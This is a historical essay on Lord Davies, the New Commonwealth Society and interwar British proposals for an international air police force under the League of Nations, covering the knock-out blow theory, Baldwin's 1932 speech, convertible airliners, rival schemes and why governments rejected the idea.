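# Lord Davies, the New Commonwealth Society and the Proposal for an International Air Police

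## Why people in the 1930s wanted an international air force

In the 1930s David Davies, a rich Welsh Liberal who became Lord Davies in 1932, led a British campaign for an international police force. The force would serve under an international authority, enforce the rulings of an international court and stop any state that attacked another. Davies wanted it to have land, sea and air arms, but the air arm drew most of the attention, and people came to call it an international air force or air police. British politicians and academics had been proposing versions of the idea since 1922, and Davies founded the New Commonwealth Society in 1932 to promote it. *World police for world peace* (Holman 2010) traces enthusiasm for the idea to two legacies of the First World War: the liberal belief that international law could prevent war, and a new theory that nothing could stop a bomber.

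### A League without forces of its own

The League of Nations, which began in January 1920, was the victors' attempt to act on that belief in law. Every member had a vote in its Assembly, and the great powers held permanent seats on a smaller Council. In the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, members promised to take dangerous disputes to arbitration, a court or the Council, and to wait three months after the ruling before going to war. Under Article 10 they also promised to protect one another's territory and independence against outside attack. By the mid-1930s people used the term "collective security" for this kind of arrangement, in which members treat an attack on one as a matter for all to resist.

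Under Article 16 of the League Covenant, if a member went to war in breach of its promises, the others had to cut off all trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately. The Council had a duty only "to recommend" what armed forces each government should contribute, and under Article 5 almost any decision needed the agreement of every member at the meeting. Each government would then decide for itself whether to send troops, ships or aircraft. The word "air" was a late addition to the article. The annotated text in the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* shows that the draft of 7 May 1919 mentioned only military and naval forces.

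The American president, Woodrow Wilson, had first wanted something stronger. In his original draft, a state that broke its covenant would automatically be "at war with all the other members". His Secretary of State, Robert Lansing, pointed out that only Congress could take the United States into a war. Wilson therefore changed the wording so that members would merely deem the offender to have committed an act of war against them, and each could choose its response (Sharp, 2013). The French thought this useless, and their premier, Georges Clemenceau, argued for an international army, which the British and Americans would not accept, according to White's *The League of Nations, autonomy and collective security*. Léon Bourgeois, a French delegate on the drafting commission, warned that without a force always ready to act the Covenant would become "a rather ornate piece of literature". Wilson's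 British deputy, the Conservative Lord Robert Cecil, had doubts about Article 10, asking "Yes, but do any of us mean it?", but both men trusted public opinion rather than force.

Several members of the League of Nations did not want to be bound to defend the others. The American Senate refused to ratify the peace treaty, so the United States never joined. Canada tried four times to delete or weaken Article 10 of the League's Covenant. By 1926, Sharp writes, the British Foreign Office had accepted that each state would decide for itself whether to contribute to any collective action. Two attempts to strengthen the League, the Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance of 1923 and the Geneva Protocol of 1924, both failed. Even a modest amendment of 1921, which would have stopped the Council from counting the vote of the state it was accusing, never came into force.

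A League that worked this slowly might still have been some use against an army, which needs time to mobilise and march, but it looked hopeless against aircraft. If a war could be over in days, the victim would surrender before the Council had finished discussing its recommendation.

### The knock-out blow

Many people in Britain believed that a war could be over in days. The aviation pioneer Claude Grahame-White and the journalist Harry Harper had sketched the theory of the knock-out blow in 1916, but it became popular through a series of articles in *The Times* in March 1922 by Brigadier-General P.R.C. Groves. He had the standing to frighten people, having been Director of Flying Operations at the Air Ministry in 1918 and then, according to Holman's website, Airminded, Britain's air representative at the peace conference and on the League's advisory commission.

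According to the theory, aircraft could fly over the armies and fleets that had once stood between an enemy and a country's cities. Each side would therefore immediately attack the other's dockyards, arsenals, factories and large towns. It would send thousands of bombers carrying high explosive, incendiaries and poison gas, and the defenders would be unable to stop them. Civilians would lose morale and force their government to surrender. The war might last only days or weeks, with casualties possibly in the millions, and Britain would lose before it could use its navy, army or industry.

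Other airmen predicted the same kind of attack. Sir Frederick Sykes, in a book that The Spectator (1922) reviewed that July, described "huge day and night bombers" gathering at the declaration of war to attack the enemy's centres of population. By the 1930s the theory was close to an orthodoxy that both pacifists and militarists accepted, according to *The Next War in the Air* (Holman, 2009). The Royal Air Force (RAF) even staged such an attack as public entertainment. At the air display of 2 July 1927, two squadrons of "hostile" bombers headed for London, according to Holman's *The meaning of Hendon*. Two squadrons of British fighters intercepted them, which Groves's readers had little reason to expect in a real war.

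The evidence for all this was thin. German raids in the First World War had covered a good deal of Britain without being very heavy, and nobody had yet seen bombing drive a government to surrender. The argument relied mostly on the assumption that terror among civilians would lead to national collapse. That assumption proved wrong in 1940 and 1941, when German bombing killed a great many people but caused no collapse. Holman's later book, also called *The Next War in the Air*, describes the knock-out blow as "a myth with consequences".

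People who accepted the theory disagreed about what to do. Groves and other writers, mostly conservatives, wanted the RAF to have parity in size with the biggest air force within striking distance, which in 1922 was France's. The left preferred disarmament. Holman describes the internationalisation of aviation as a third way. It meant moving air forces, airlines or both from national to international ownership or command. Some people in all parties supported it.

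### What Baldwin said in November 1932

On 10 November 1932, the eve of Armistice Day, the House of Commons debated a Labour motion for a large and immediate reduction of armaments. Stanley Baldwin spoke last for the government. He had twice been prime minister and was now Lord President of the Council, but he mattered mainly because he led the Conservatives, by far the largest party in the governing coalition. He told the House that "the bomber will always get through," which became the best-known statement of the fear of bombing.

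According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Baldwin argued that no country could put up enough fighters to stop bombers. The bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a single large town would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of sky, perhaps full of cloud and fog. He concluded that the only defence was attack, which meant killing "more women and children more quickly than the enemy". His reasoning was reasonable as long as fighter pilots had to find bombers by eye, but radar, which British scientists first demonstrated in 1935, removed that limitation.

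Baldwin then rejected most of the remedies under discussion at the Disarmament Conference in Geneva. If nations limited the size of aircraft, he said, scientists would invent a powerful bomb "about the size of a walnut". A ban on bombing civilians could not hold while munitions areas were worth destroying. A ban on all bombing would last only until some country became desperate, and he reminded the House that Britain had been quick to use gas and to bomb towns once its enemies had done so. He favoured the remaining remedy, abolishing the world's air forces, if it was possible, but airliners would survive abolition, and "in civil aviation there are the potential bombers". He therefore said that the nations with air forces, and Germany as well, should give their full attention to finding out whether they could control civil flying.

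This part of the speech is much less familiar. Airminded (2007) calls it a slender hope, but enough to save the speech from being a mere counsel of despair. Baldwin complained that "nobody knows quite what it means" when people spoke of international control. He asked only for an investigation and never mentioned an international air force. His support shows how far the worry about airliners had spread beyond the left, but he was not a convert to Davies's cause. The House rejected Labour's motion by 402 votes to 44.

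Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) examines a later debate in which Baldwin took his sentence as proof that Britain needed parity in the air, and Labour took it as proof that air armaments were futile. Nobody disputed that it was true. Public opinion, meanwhile, strongly favoured abolishing military aircraft. In 1934 and 1935 campaigners held the Peace Ballot, an unofficial nationwide poll on collective security. Some 9.6 million participants wanted to do away with military aircraft entirely, a figure that *Spectre and spectacle* (2023) cites as evidence that the fear went well beyond the political elite.

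### Airliners as bombers

Baldwin had raised the problem of convertibility, the possibility of turning civil airliners into bombers. If every state scrapped its air force but kept its airlines, and mechanics could quickly fit airliners with bombs, the state with the most airliners would become the strongest air power in the world. Its neighbours would have destroyed the aircraft they might have used to hit back. A ban on military aircraft alone could therefore leave everyone less safe.

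British writers were worried about Germany in particular. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden it an air force, but its civil aviation was thriving. *The shadow of the airliner* (Holman, 2013) traces the idea of the "commercial bomber", an airliner converted for bombing, to Britain late in the First World War. This idea made even a disarmed Germany look dangerous. Groves had wanted the government to exploit the idea by subsidising British airlines in peacetime, because they could provide the basis of a huge bomber fleet in wartime at less expense than a larger regular RAF.

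Because airliners could be converted into bombers, people who hoped to abolish air forces had reason to want international control of the airlines too. They also had reason to keep some bombers in international hands, in case a state secretly armed its airliners. This is largely why proposals to internationalise civil and military aviation usually went together. George Lansbury, the Labour leader, gave another reason for internationalising civil aviation when he told the Commons in the same debate that it would end quarrels over air routes and air stations.

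The technical case that airliners could be converted into bombers was weak, and *The Shadow of the Airliner* calls the commercial bomber "a mirage". The idea still shaped the disarmament debate for years. Talk of it faded only after 1935, when rearmament began in earnest and purpose-built bombers became so numerous that converted airliners no longer mattered.

### From earmarked squadrons to a single air force

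Writers had imagined a world air police before any aircraft could do the job. In Rudyard Kipling's story "As easy as A.B.C." (1912), an Aerial Board of Control rules the world of 2150 through its monopoly on flying. In 1918 Britain, France, Italy and the United States formed a joint bomber force, too late to see action. Politicians gave little thought to a permanent force until Groves's articles drew their attention to the idea.

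Robert Cecil made the first notable proposal in 1922, while he was representing South Africa in the League's Assembly. States would sign a mutual guarantee, and each would earmark a considerable number of its own aircraft "to crush anyone who ventured on a sudden air attack". The squadrons would stay national. Groves welcomed the plan in *The Times* as the most promising that any League member had yet made. Holman points out that his support is less surprising given that he had suggested something similar to the first Assembly in 1920, without success.

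In 1927 Philip Noel Baker, then a professor of international relations in London, also proposed relying on contingents from national air forces, but he wanted "skeleton bases and depôts" ready for foreign squadrons that came to help a threatened country. Aircraft could cross a frontier in minutes, but they could do little on the other side without fuel, bombs and mechanics. Such bases were a step towards an organisation with its own aerodromes and staff.

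Neither scheme closed the gap in the Covenant. A squadron that a government had earmarked for the League still took its orders from that government, which could find reasons to keep it at home. William McDougall, a psychologist known for his work on crowds, went much further in *Janus*, also published in 1927. Holman thinks his may be the first full proposal for an international air force. McDougall wanted nations to disband their air forces, so that a "comparatively small" international one, stationed at a few well-chosen centres, would be enough to guarantee everyone against sudden attack. The force would preserve the status quo while the International Court settled a dispute, and if any party broke the peace, the Court would send aircraft against it until it submitted. McDougall thought nobody would resist because resistance would be hopeless, and that in time nations might give up their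 other armaments as well.

The plan works only if no other air force exists, because only then can the international force be small. A hidden national squadron would defeat it, as would a fleet of converted airliners, if one believed these were a military threat. McDougall's scheme also required governments to give up their air forces before they had seen the new police at work. Winston Churchill regretted in 1929 that the Covenant had not reserved air power to the League from the start, when it might have been easier.

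### The example of the empire

McDougall also expected his air force to protect civilisation from "barbaric hordes". The scheme seemed practicable partly because Britain was already using aircraft as a kind of police in territories it controlled. In 1920 the RAF helped to put down a long-running revolt in British Somaliland, and from 1922 it had charge of military control in Iraq, where it bombed villages that defied the authorities. Aircraft were cheaper than the columns of troops they replaced. Waqar Zaidi, in *Controlling Scientific War* (2021), argues that this apparent success in holding vast territories cheaply convinced internationalists that aviation was the only weapon with which an international organisation could enforce its decisions.

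The RAF's experience in Iraq was a poor guide to Europe, because Iraqi villagers had no aircraft or aircraft factories, while a European aggressor would have plenty of both. McDougall's condition would have removed that difference, but it was a lot to ask of the great powers, since it would have left them as defenceless against the international air force as the villagers were against the RAF.

### Davies before 1930

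Davies had taken an interest in an international police force before most of this happened. He was born in 1880, the grandson of a Welsh coal magnate, and inherited a business empire, £2 million and 100,000 acres of land. *Solving the 'Problem' of the Twentieth Century* (Lawry, 2022) describes him as a generous donor to tuberculosis sanatoriums and workers' housing who made little impact as Liberal MP for Montgomeryshire, a seat he won unopposed in 1906. During the First World War he led a battalion of the Royal Welch Fusiliers and bought it field telephones and bicycles with his own money. In June 1916 he became parliamentary private secretary to David Lloyd George, then War Secretary, and was soon deeply involved in the plot to make him prime minister. After it succeeded, Davies joined the new prime minister's secretariat and regularly sent Lloyd George notes lecturing him on the war effort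 and on their colleagues. Lloyd George dismissed him in July 1917, citing rumours that Davies's money was keeping him away from the front. Lawry considers the charge entirely unfair.

Davies took up the cause of the League. He helped to found the League of Nations Union, the mass-membership group that supported it in Britain, worked in the Union with Cecil and Noel Baker, and chaired its Welsh National Council. On 20 November 1919 he asked the government whether anyone was looking into "the formation of an international police force", which he wanted in order to reduce national spending on armaments and put an adequate sanction behind the League's decisions (Hansard, 1919). The minister replied that this would be a matter for the League's Council, which could not meet until the peace treaty came into force. Davies's question did not mention aircraft, and it came more than two years before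 Groves's articles. He already wanted force behind international law, and the fear of the bomber later gave him a much larger audience. He left the Commons in 1929, quarrelling with the local Liberals when they chose an ally of Lloyd George to succeed him, and the next year he published his plan as *The Problem of the Twentieth Century*.

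## How the international police force was meant to work

In *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930), Davies argued that the world needs machinery for justice to prevent war. He thought justice depended on disarmament, because a state with a strong army would use it to get what it thought it deserved. Disarmament in turn depended on security, which "cannot be purchased without the establishment of sanctions", a line from the book's opening pages quoted in Aberystwyth University's summary, also titled *The Problem of the Twentieth Century*. By sanctions he ultimately meant armed force. He expected it to make war rarer, as judges and policemen had made crime rarer, but not to abolish it.

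Davies argued that the force should be set up first and that states would then disarm of their own accord. When he put the idea to the House of Lords in April 1934, Lord Ponsonby, who led the Labour peers, said that many more people would support it if total national disarmament came with it. Davies replied that this was bound to happen. According to Hansard (1934), he argued that private individuals had stopped carrying arms because the sheriff and the constable had made them pointless, and that disarmament conferences had made the mistake of seeking disarmament before a police force existed.

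The problem with this is that the force would have to be stronger than any national army from its first day, when those armies would still exist. Otherwise it could not provide the security that was supposed to make them disappear.

### From a dispute to an order

A dispute would go first to the equity tribunal, a court of statesmen, lawyers and technical experts that could apply existing law and also change a border or treaty it found unfair. Hungary, for example, had lost most of its territory under the peace treaty of 1920. An ordinary court could only have confirmed that the treaty was valid, but the equity tribunal could have moved the border. Davies thought the League's provision for revising treaties very inadequate. He cited Manchuria, which Japan had seized from China in 1931. The League had no permanent body to hear the case and took a long time to send a commission of inquiry under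 Lord Lytton.

In *Force* (1934), Davies explained why he preferred a tribunal to a parliament of nations. According to Aberystwyth University's summary of the book, also titled *Force*, he argued that equal votes would be unfair because states differ so much in population, territory and development. He thought a fair system of unequal votes was possible, but that it would be more practical to submit political disputes to impartial judges.

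If the losing state rejected a ruling, the international police would impose it. The minister who answered Davies in the Lords pointed out that the police would then be using force to revise frontiers, although Davies had just said that force must no longer be an instrument of policy. The minister saw very little difference between an international body using force this way and a nation doing so. A state that refused to give up a province could be attacked without having attacked anyone. Davies did not address the point in his reply.

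An executive would order the force to act. In the 1930 book this was a committee on which the Great Powers had permanent seats and smaller countries took turns. It would instruct the force and tell member states to mobilise. By 1934 Davies's New Commonwealth Society was proposing a bolder scheme. Helena Swanwick, a pacifist who had led the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, described it in *Pooled Security* (1934) in order to attack it. According to her, the new authority would at first be purely European. Its members would be experts who did not represent governments, and they would decide by majority vote.

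Ponsonby had asked who would order the force to act. He said the League had adopted Lytton's report condemning Japan and then done nothing, because each government judged the aggressor as a possible friend or an economic rival. Majority voting would stop one government from blocking action, and independent experts might care less about trade and alliances. But governments would then be letting people they did not control decide whether to go to war, which was much more than the League Covenant required of them.

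The executive's orders would go to a "high constable", the commander of the whole force. The post would rotate among the Great Powers at first and later go to the best candidate. Constables for the navy, the air force, the artillery and chemical weapons would serve under him. Davies proposed putting their headquarters in Palestine, then under British rule, because several religions met there and desert and sea made it easy to defend. The force would have further bases at places such as Gibraltar and Panama. Palestine would also house its arsenal. Lawry finds it hard to see how stockpiling weapons in a region already suffering political violence could have been anything but disastrous.

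Davies cited the Allies in the First World War as proof that officers of many nations could serve under one command. Ponsonby answered that even three nations in desperate danger had needed more than two years to agree on it. The Lord Chairman, a former delegate at Geneva, objected more persuasively that the Allies had faced a common enemy, whereas the potential enemy of an international police force would be one of its own governing members. Every member would want to see the war plans before voting money for them, so the future aggressor would know the plans in advance. Davies told the Lords that military experts should settle such questions once the principle was agreed. He did address recruitment and supply, saying that the French Foreign Legion had no trouble recruiting from every country in Europe and that licensed arms firms could supply the force and sell to no one else.

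### Dividing the weapons

Davies considered three ways of raising the force. Member states could promise quotas from their own armed services and mobilise them in a crisis. Alternatively, the international authority could keep a permanent army, navy and air force of its own. He preferred the third, a mixture in which a permanent force would react at once and national quotas would reinforce it. In peacetime the national units would keep order at home.

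Five principles applied to any such force, according to Holman:

1. It must be superior in numbers and weapons to any possible enemy, including states outside the League, such as the United States and the Soviet Union.
2. It must have no power to intervene in the domestic affairs of League members.
3. It must protect only the states that contribute to it, so that nobody can enjoy its protection without paying.
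4. It must have a single command under the League.
5. It must include land, sea and air arms, so that no country has to give up a large navy while another keeps a large army.

Davies argued that the mixed scheme could leave every state with troops without breaking the first principle, because of what he called the principle of differentiation. He thought that science had for the first time made it possible to sort weapons into two kinds. A government needs only fairly weak weapons to keep order among its own citizens, most of whom obey the law. It needs powerful weapons only to fight other states, so it should hand those over to the international authority. National troops could then be numerous without endangering the international force.

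Davies therefore wanted to reserve the newest weapons for the force rather than abolish them. In the Lords he named four that had emerged in the previous 25 or 30 years: the submarine, the aeroplane, the tank and poison gas. Swanwick lists the same four as weapons that the Society's authority would eventually have in its sole possession, and quotes a phrase that extends the claim to "all new and super-weapons" of the last 25 years.

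The division of weapons between states and the international force could not be permanent. Davies himself told the Lords that nobody could set limits to the advance of science, so somebody would have to keep identifying new weapons and taking them away from the states that had invented them. The Lord Chairman added that the strongest military power in future would be the nation that could turn its factories to war production fastest, whatever weapons it held in peacetime. An international force would have to strike a disobedient state at once and occupy its territory before its industry could rearm it. That would require a large army with ships always ready to carry it, which is hard to reconcile with the small, efficient police that many supporters had in mind.

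### From all arms to aircraft

In 1930 Davies wrote that "the chariots of the air will play a decisive part" in time, but that aircraft were not yet ready and the force should not begin by relying on air power alone. In 1934, in *Force and the Future*, he claimed that a nation with undisputed mastery of the air could already "annihilate with ease every living person in a hostile country". By then the Society's publications dealt almost entirely with the air arm. That year the Society presented a detailed scheme, *An International Air Force*, to a peace congress in Brussels, with the main base again in Palestine.

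Aircraft had not improved enough in four years to justify such a change, but fear of the knock-out blow had grown, and an air force was much easier to explain to the public than a reorganised League with four kinds of constable. Davies never formally gave up the other arms, and other supporters also wanted them. A contributor to The Spectator (1934) argued that even the most stubborn nation comes to its senses when a navy blockades its harbours.

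The emphasis on aircraft also changed the area the force was meant to cover. The force proposed in 1930 had to be strong enough to match the United States. In 1934 Davies told the Lords that bombers could fly only some hundreds of miles, so America and Britain could not bomb each other. He argued that the force should therefore begin in Europe. Ponsonby called this "rather a new departure".

According to Holman, Davies rejected the idea that reprisal bombing was an effective deterrent. Yet he also told the Lords that the only sure defence was to convince an aggressor of "the certainty of an overwhelming reprisal by a superior force" under international control. The two statements are consistent if he objected only to nations carrying out reprisals on their own.

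### Interceptors or bombers

In 1934 Philip Noel Baker published perhaps the most influential plan of the decade, intended to avoid bombing cities altogether. He had proposed only national contingents and skeleton bases in 1927, but now he wanted a single corps that the League would recruit, equip and pay. It would operate only in Europe at first. The chief of staff would come from a smaller country such as Sweden or the Netherlands. The bases would also be in smaller countries, so that no powerful government could seize them and use the League's aircraft against a weaker neighbour. They would have underground hangars proof against bombs and gas.

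Noel Baker thought that 1,000 aircraft would be enough to begin with, at a cost of no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on national air forces. The aircraft would be interceptors, fast fighters designed to shoot down bombers. Like Baldwin, he thought that fighters could not stop modern bombers, but his plan assumed that national air forces no longer existed, so the interceptors would meet only airliners converted into bombers, which would be slower and clumsier. In peacetime, detachments would be stationed at aerodromes across Europe to watch for such conversions. In a crisis, they could also monitor troop movements or carry negotiators.

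Lord Cecil supported a limited force of this kind in the Lords debate. He thought Davies's larger scheme was politically impractical, but that a force dealing only with the misuse of civil aircraft need not be very big. Even Swanwick conceded that most of Noel Baker's scheme might fairly be called police work, though she doubted that anyone could identify an aggressor as easily as he supposed.

Noel Baker's plan still allowed some bombing. The "strongest weapon" of his air police was an attack on the aerodromes from which an aggressor was flying. If raids on cities continued despite every warning, the League would mobilise the rest of the world's airliners to bomb the aggressor's cities, with the interceptors as escorts. He considered this a desperate last resort and doubted that it would happen. Philip Mumford, a former RAF officer, thought that any interceptor force would be drawn into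 attacking military targets, so he preferred one openly equipped to do so. He ruled out attacks on civilians. His position was more candid than Noel Baker's, but it depended on bomber crews being able to hit a dockyard without hitting the surrounding town.

Jonathan Griffin, the editor of *Essential News*, hoped to make a separate air force largely unnecessary. In *Britain's Air Policy* (1935) he described a committee's plan for a corporation called World Airways, which would own all the world's civil aircraft and aerodromes. A directorate of transport ministers would supervise the corporation. No country could supply more than 10 per cent of the corporation's staff, so no government could count on the crews to obey it. The public would buy shares at post offices, and the corporation could not insure its property against war, so that ordinary shareholders would lose money even from wars their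 own country stayed out of.

If war came, the signatories of the disarmament agreement that were not at war could vote by a two-thirds majority to use the airliners against the aggressor. Griffin saw international ownership and an international air force as substitutes, so that more complete international ownership would allow a smaller air force, but most supporters still wanted both.

### How big the force would have to be

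Noel Baker's figure of 1,000 aircraft depended on every important state giving up its air force. A reviewer in The Spectator (1935) was sure that a strong enough air patrol could stop an invasion if nobody hampered it, but noted that Germany had just suddenly created an air force, which had seemed out of the question.

By the time L.E.O. Charlton, a socialist and former RAF air commodore, published *The Menace of the Clouds* in 1937, it was clear that neither Germany nor Italy would join the international air force. He therefore proposed that it should be one-third stronger than the largest remaining national air force. He thought this meant about 3,000 aircraft, which implies a rival force of about 2,250.

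The rule is expensive. Every time the rival adds 300 aircraft, the force must add 400. At Noel Baker's price of £20,000 per aircraft per year, 3,000 aircraft would cost £60 million a year, and the states outside would not be paying their share. The rule is also based only on the largest rival. If a second hostile power had 1,500 aircraft, the two together would have 3,750 and would outnumber the force, which would need 5,000 to recover its margin.

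Davies argued in 1934 that small states could make up for an absent Great Power. Europe's 23 smaller nations, he said, paid 306 units towards the League's expenses, and its four Great Powers paid 323. But these payments did not measure capacity to build aircraft, and a Great Power that stayed outside would also be the most likely enemy. Davies denied that a force without some of the powers would be just another alliance. Its members, he said, would submit their own disputes to a tribunal, and outsiders could join at any time on equal terms. These rules would have made the force legally different from an alliance, but to the German government in 1937, 3,000 aircraft under the command of its rivals would have looked much like one.

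Charlton did not share others' scruples about bombing. His book ends with a story in which Italy attacks Egypt and an "International Strategic Reserve" bombs Italian ports and dams until civilians panic and the war ends. A force large enough to defeat a Great Power would deliver the same knock-out blow as a national air force, but under international command.

### The objections and the replies

J.M. Spaight, a lawyer and Air Ministry civil servant, objected to Davies's plan on the grounds that a European federation would have to come before the air force. He argued that no nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace, and cited the failed treaties of 1923 and 1924 as proof. In the meantime, states could extend regional pacts like that of Locarno, under which Britain and Italy had guaranteed the frontiers between Germany and its western neighbours. Davies replied that the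 Covenant had already taken away the right to go to war except under certain conditions, so an international force would not take any further rights from governments. This answers only half of the objection, because a government that promises not to start a war still commands its own bombers.

Spaight later changed his mind about part of this. In *World Air Police* (1944), he backed a force of national contingents because he could not see the United States or the Soviet Union accepting anything more integrated. He believed it could defeat a secondary power but not one of the first rank, so he had given up Davies's first principle, superiority over everyone.

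In *New wars for old* (1934), subtitled "a reply to the Rt. Hon. Lord Davies and others", Swanwick argued that a knock-out blow would come without warning, so the force would probably arrive too late to do anything except devastate the aggressor's country. The threat of the force might even start a war, because a state that expected the League to rule against it would have reason to attack first. Noel Baker's underground hangars would have helped the force survive such an attack but would not have removed the reason for making it. Supporters relied on deterrence, which works only if the state believes that it would lose even after striking first.

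Swanwick added in *Pooled Security* that the prospect of having to fight would corrupt the verdict. A judge in a national court has nothing to do with the consequences of his judgment, but a government that votes to condemn another may have to go to war with it. Davies's panel of experts was a partial answer, although she expected the powers to "wangle a majority" on whatever body they set up. Sir Norman Angell, a well-known writer on peace, defended pooled force against her. He agreed that any use of it would cause terrible misery, but argued that since people insisted on having armed forces, it was better to put these into a collective system than to leave them to each nation. In *Frankenstein and His Monster* (1934), Swanwick proposed instead to abolish military aviation and internationalise the airlines, without any air police. She admitted that a state might still misuse its airliners,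 and she had no means of stopping one that did.

The communist journalist Tom Wintringham attacked the word "police". He wrote that assuming an international police force would be benevolent was "slightly ludicrous suburbanism", natural in Hampstead Garden Suburb but not among workers who had met police violence. A letter in The Spectator's *International Force* (1934) had argued that police differ from soldiers in their purpose, which is to keep the law, however heavily armed they are. Wintringham objected to whose law they would keep, and the supporters had little answer to this. Clement Attlee, then Labour's deputy leader, even proposed in a Society pamphlet that the international air force should take over the RAF's work in Iraq, "preserving order in unquiet areas on the borders of civilisation".

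H.N. Brailsford, a veteran left-wing journalist, wanted an international police force eventually, but only under a world federation of socialist states. He thought it would create "a stifling international despotism" if the existing League controlled it. Davies could answer that the tribunal would let dissatisfied nations change the settlement peacefully, and that his plan forbade interference in domestic affairs. But if the force held every aircraft, tank and submarine, nobody could make it obey that rule. The Lord Chairman, from the opposite side of politics, raised the same fear. He warned that a commander who disagreed with the League's Council might take over the government, as the Praetorian Guard had done in Rome. Davies's reply to the Lords dealt with recruits and arms contracts but did not mention the Praetorians.

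## How the Society campaigned and why governments refused

In January 1932 Davies wrote to a former Liberal MP, Sir John Herbert Lewis, complaining that he could not get a hearing. He had published his plan but no longer had a seat in Parliament, and according to Lawry he was prepared to join Labour and return to the Commons if he had to. Early that year the executive committee of the League of Nations Union discussed an international air police, but it backed away from the idea to satisfy the Union's Conservatives. The Union wanted to keep its mass membership, which ran from Conservatives to pacifists, so it said little beyond urging people to support the League. Lawry thinks this setback probably led Davies to start his own group, although Davies never said so.

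### A society for influential people

Davies chaired the New Commonwealth Society's preliminary meeting on 26 May 1932, the same month the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, nominated him for a peerage. George Barnes, a former Labour leader, became president. Davies was treasurer and chairman of the executive committee, and subsidised the Society heavily. Lord Cecil and William Temple, the Archbishop of York, were among the founders.

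The Society sought members who could put its programme into effect or persuade those who could, and did not try to match the Union's size. It had 1,772 members by 1936, according to *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, and about 2,000 by 1937. It published a monthly magazine from 1932, a quarterly from 1935 and many pamphlets. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen wrote the first monograph for its research bureau. When Labour issued a statement in July 1933 calling for an international force, Davies agreed to write an appreciation of it for the magazine. The Society planned to send copies to Labour members and offer the article to the *Daily Herald*.

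The Society also had branches in France, Germany and the United States. The German branch began under the Weimar Republic and survived until mid-1938, long after the Nazis had suppressed similar organisations. Friedrich Haselmayr, a general in the Nazi Party's paramilitary SA, led it, and the regime sometimes encouraged its work. The most likely explanation is that the Nazis liked the proposal for an equity tribunal, which might revise the Treaty of Versailles, and that Germany benefited from eminent people in Britain saying the treaty needed revision. The regime showed no interest in the other half of the programme, the international police. It left the League in October 1933 and was building the kind of national air force that the police was supposed to replace. The branch's survival is therefore poor evidence that Germany might have joined Davies's scheme.

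In April 1934 the Society formed a British section, with Lord Gladstone of Hawarden, a son of the Victorian prime minister, as president. Its committee had a representative from each main party: Vyvyan Adams, a little-known backbencher nominated by the Conservative leadership; Geoffrey Mander for the Liberals; and John Wilmot for Labour, standing in for Clement Attlee. On 6 November Davies gave a dinner at the Palace of Westminster to start a parliamentary group, which would hear from experts on international affairs before debates. The group soon admitted peers as well as MPs and had 82 members within a year. Membership fell to 67 at the general election of November 1935, when several Liberal members lost their seats to Labour.

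### The French plan at Geneva

The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva on 2 February 1932 with 59 countries present, was the idea's best chance. France proposed an international force at the start. In early 1933 Pierre Cot, the French air minister, argued for a narrower version in the conference's Air Committee. Under his plan, states would abolish military aircraft and internationalise their airlines, and the League would have a small force of fast aircraft to shoot down any airliners that a government converted into bombers.

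Mander told the Commons that December that Spain, Belgium and the Scandinavian countries had all supported Cot and that, apart from Britain, only Italy and Germany had opposed him. A week later he asked the Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, who had said what. Simon replied that only eight of the committee's 20 members had spoken about the air police (Hansard (1933)). Apart from France, only Belgium had been "comparatively favourable", and the other six, including Norway, had raised doubts without committing themselves. Simon had no wish to exaggerate support for the plan, and he later confirmed that a Spanish amendment still before the conference included an international police force (Hansard (1934)). But he distinguished the countries that spoke from those that did not, and Mander seems to have counted some of the silent ones as supporters.

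The larger obstacle was that the powers wanted different things. France wanted to protect the frontiers of 1919. Its plan included no tribunal to revise treaties, as Mander admitted, so Germany would have helped guard a settlement it wanted to change. Germany demanded equality in armaments. British governments did not want to promise more than the Covenant already required.

Lord Eustace Percy, a Conservative MP who had worked on drafting the League of Nations Covenant, described "trench warfare" between the French demand for security and the British refusal to supply it. He thought the British public had never wanted to police other people's quarrels. He had lost a by-election in March 1919 because voters wanted the army demobilised, and one young man told him he would vote for the Devil to get out of uniform.

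Britain's draft convention of March 1933 would have allowed six powers 500 military aircraft each. A permanent commission would then work out how to abolish military aircraft altogether, provided that civil flying could be supervised effectively. In the meantime, League inspectors would have access to airliners, but the draft did not include an air police. Britain also wanted to keep bombing for "police purposes" in its empire, which was the Air Ministry's main argument against abolishing bombers. Lord Cranborne, a Conservative who had been at Geneva, said this reservation had taken a single sitting and had never delayed the conference. Even so, it cannot have helped Britain's case for air disarmament. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference adjourned in June 1934 without a treaty.

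### "Premature and unpractical"

On 13 December 1933 Mander moved only that the House of Commons "would welcome a declaration" that the government was willing to consider an international police force under the League. He said that the larger scheme, with all arms and a tribunal, was not yet practical, and he concentrated on a League force of interceptors like Cot's. He argued that this followed from the government's own policy, since ministers said they wanted to abolish military aircraft and would then need a way to deal with airliners converted to military use.

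Davies's supporters disagreed about what they wanted. Brigadier-General Edward Spears, the Conservative who seconded him, wanted an air force for Europe but opposed internationalising the airlines, and said he did not want a super-state. Attlee wanted to abolish all national forces and said that "you must come to a super-State". The Liberal leader, Sir Herbert Samuel, had already told the House in November that the proposal would hinder the League. Lawry describes the opposition parties as amenable to Davies's ideas, but in 1933 only Labour and some Liberals were.

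Anthony Eden, then a junior minister at the Foreign Office, replied for the government. According to Hansard (1933), he said he was not personally opposed to the ideal, and then gave his reasons for rejecting it:

- In an armed world the force would need an army and a navy as well as aircraft, and would have to operate everywhere.
- Its staff would have to prepare plans against every member. An officer from country A could hardly sit through a discussion of how to bomb his own capital.
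- Somebody would have to define aggression in advance. Eden had tried the most popular definition on the wars of the previous century and could not find one case in which it picked out the real aggressor.
- The League was losing members and could not bear the extra strain.

Eden concluded that "there can only be an international police force in a disarmed world" and called the motion "premature and unpractical". Davies argued the reverse, that states would disarm only once a police force existed. Eden was probably right that no international force could have dominated the Europe of 1933. But the only route to disarmament he offered was the Geneva conference, which Germany had left two months earlier.

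He was less convincing on the narrower plan. When Mander pressed him about converted airliners, he replied that no force would be necessary if the supervision of civil aviation could be made watertight, but supporters wanted the interceptors in case that supervision failed.

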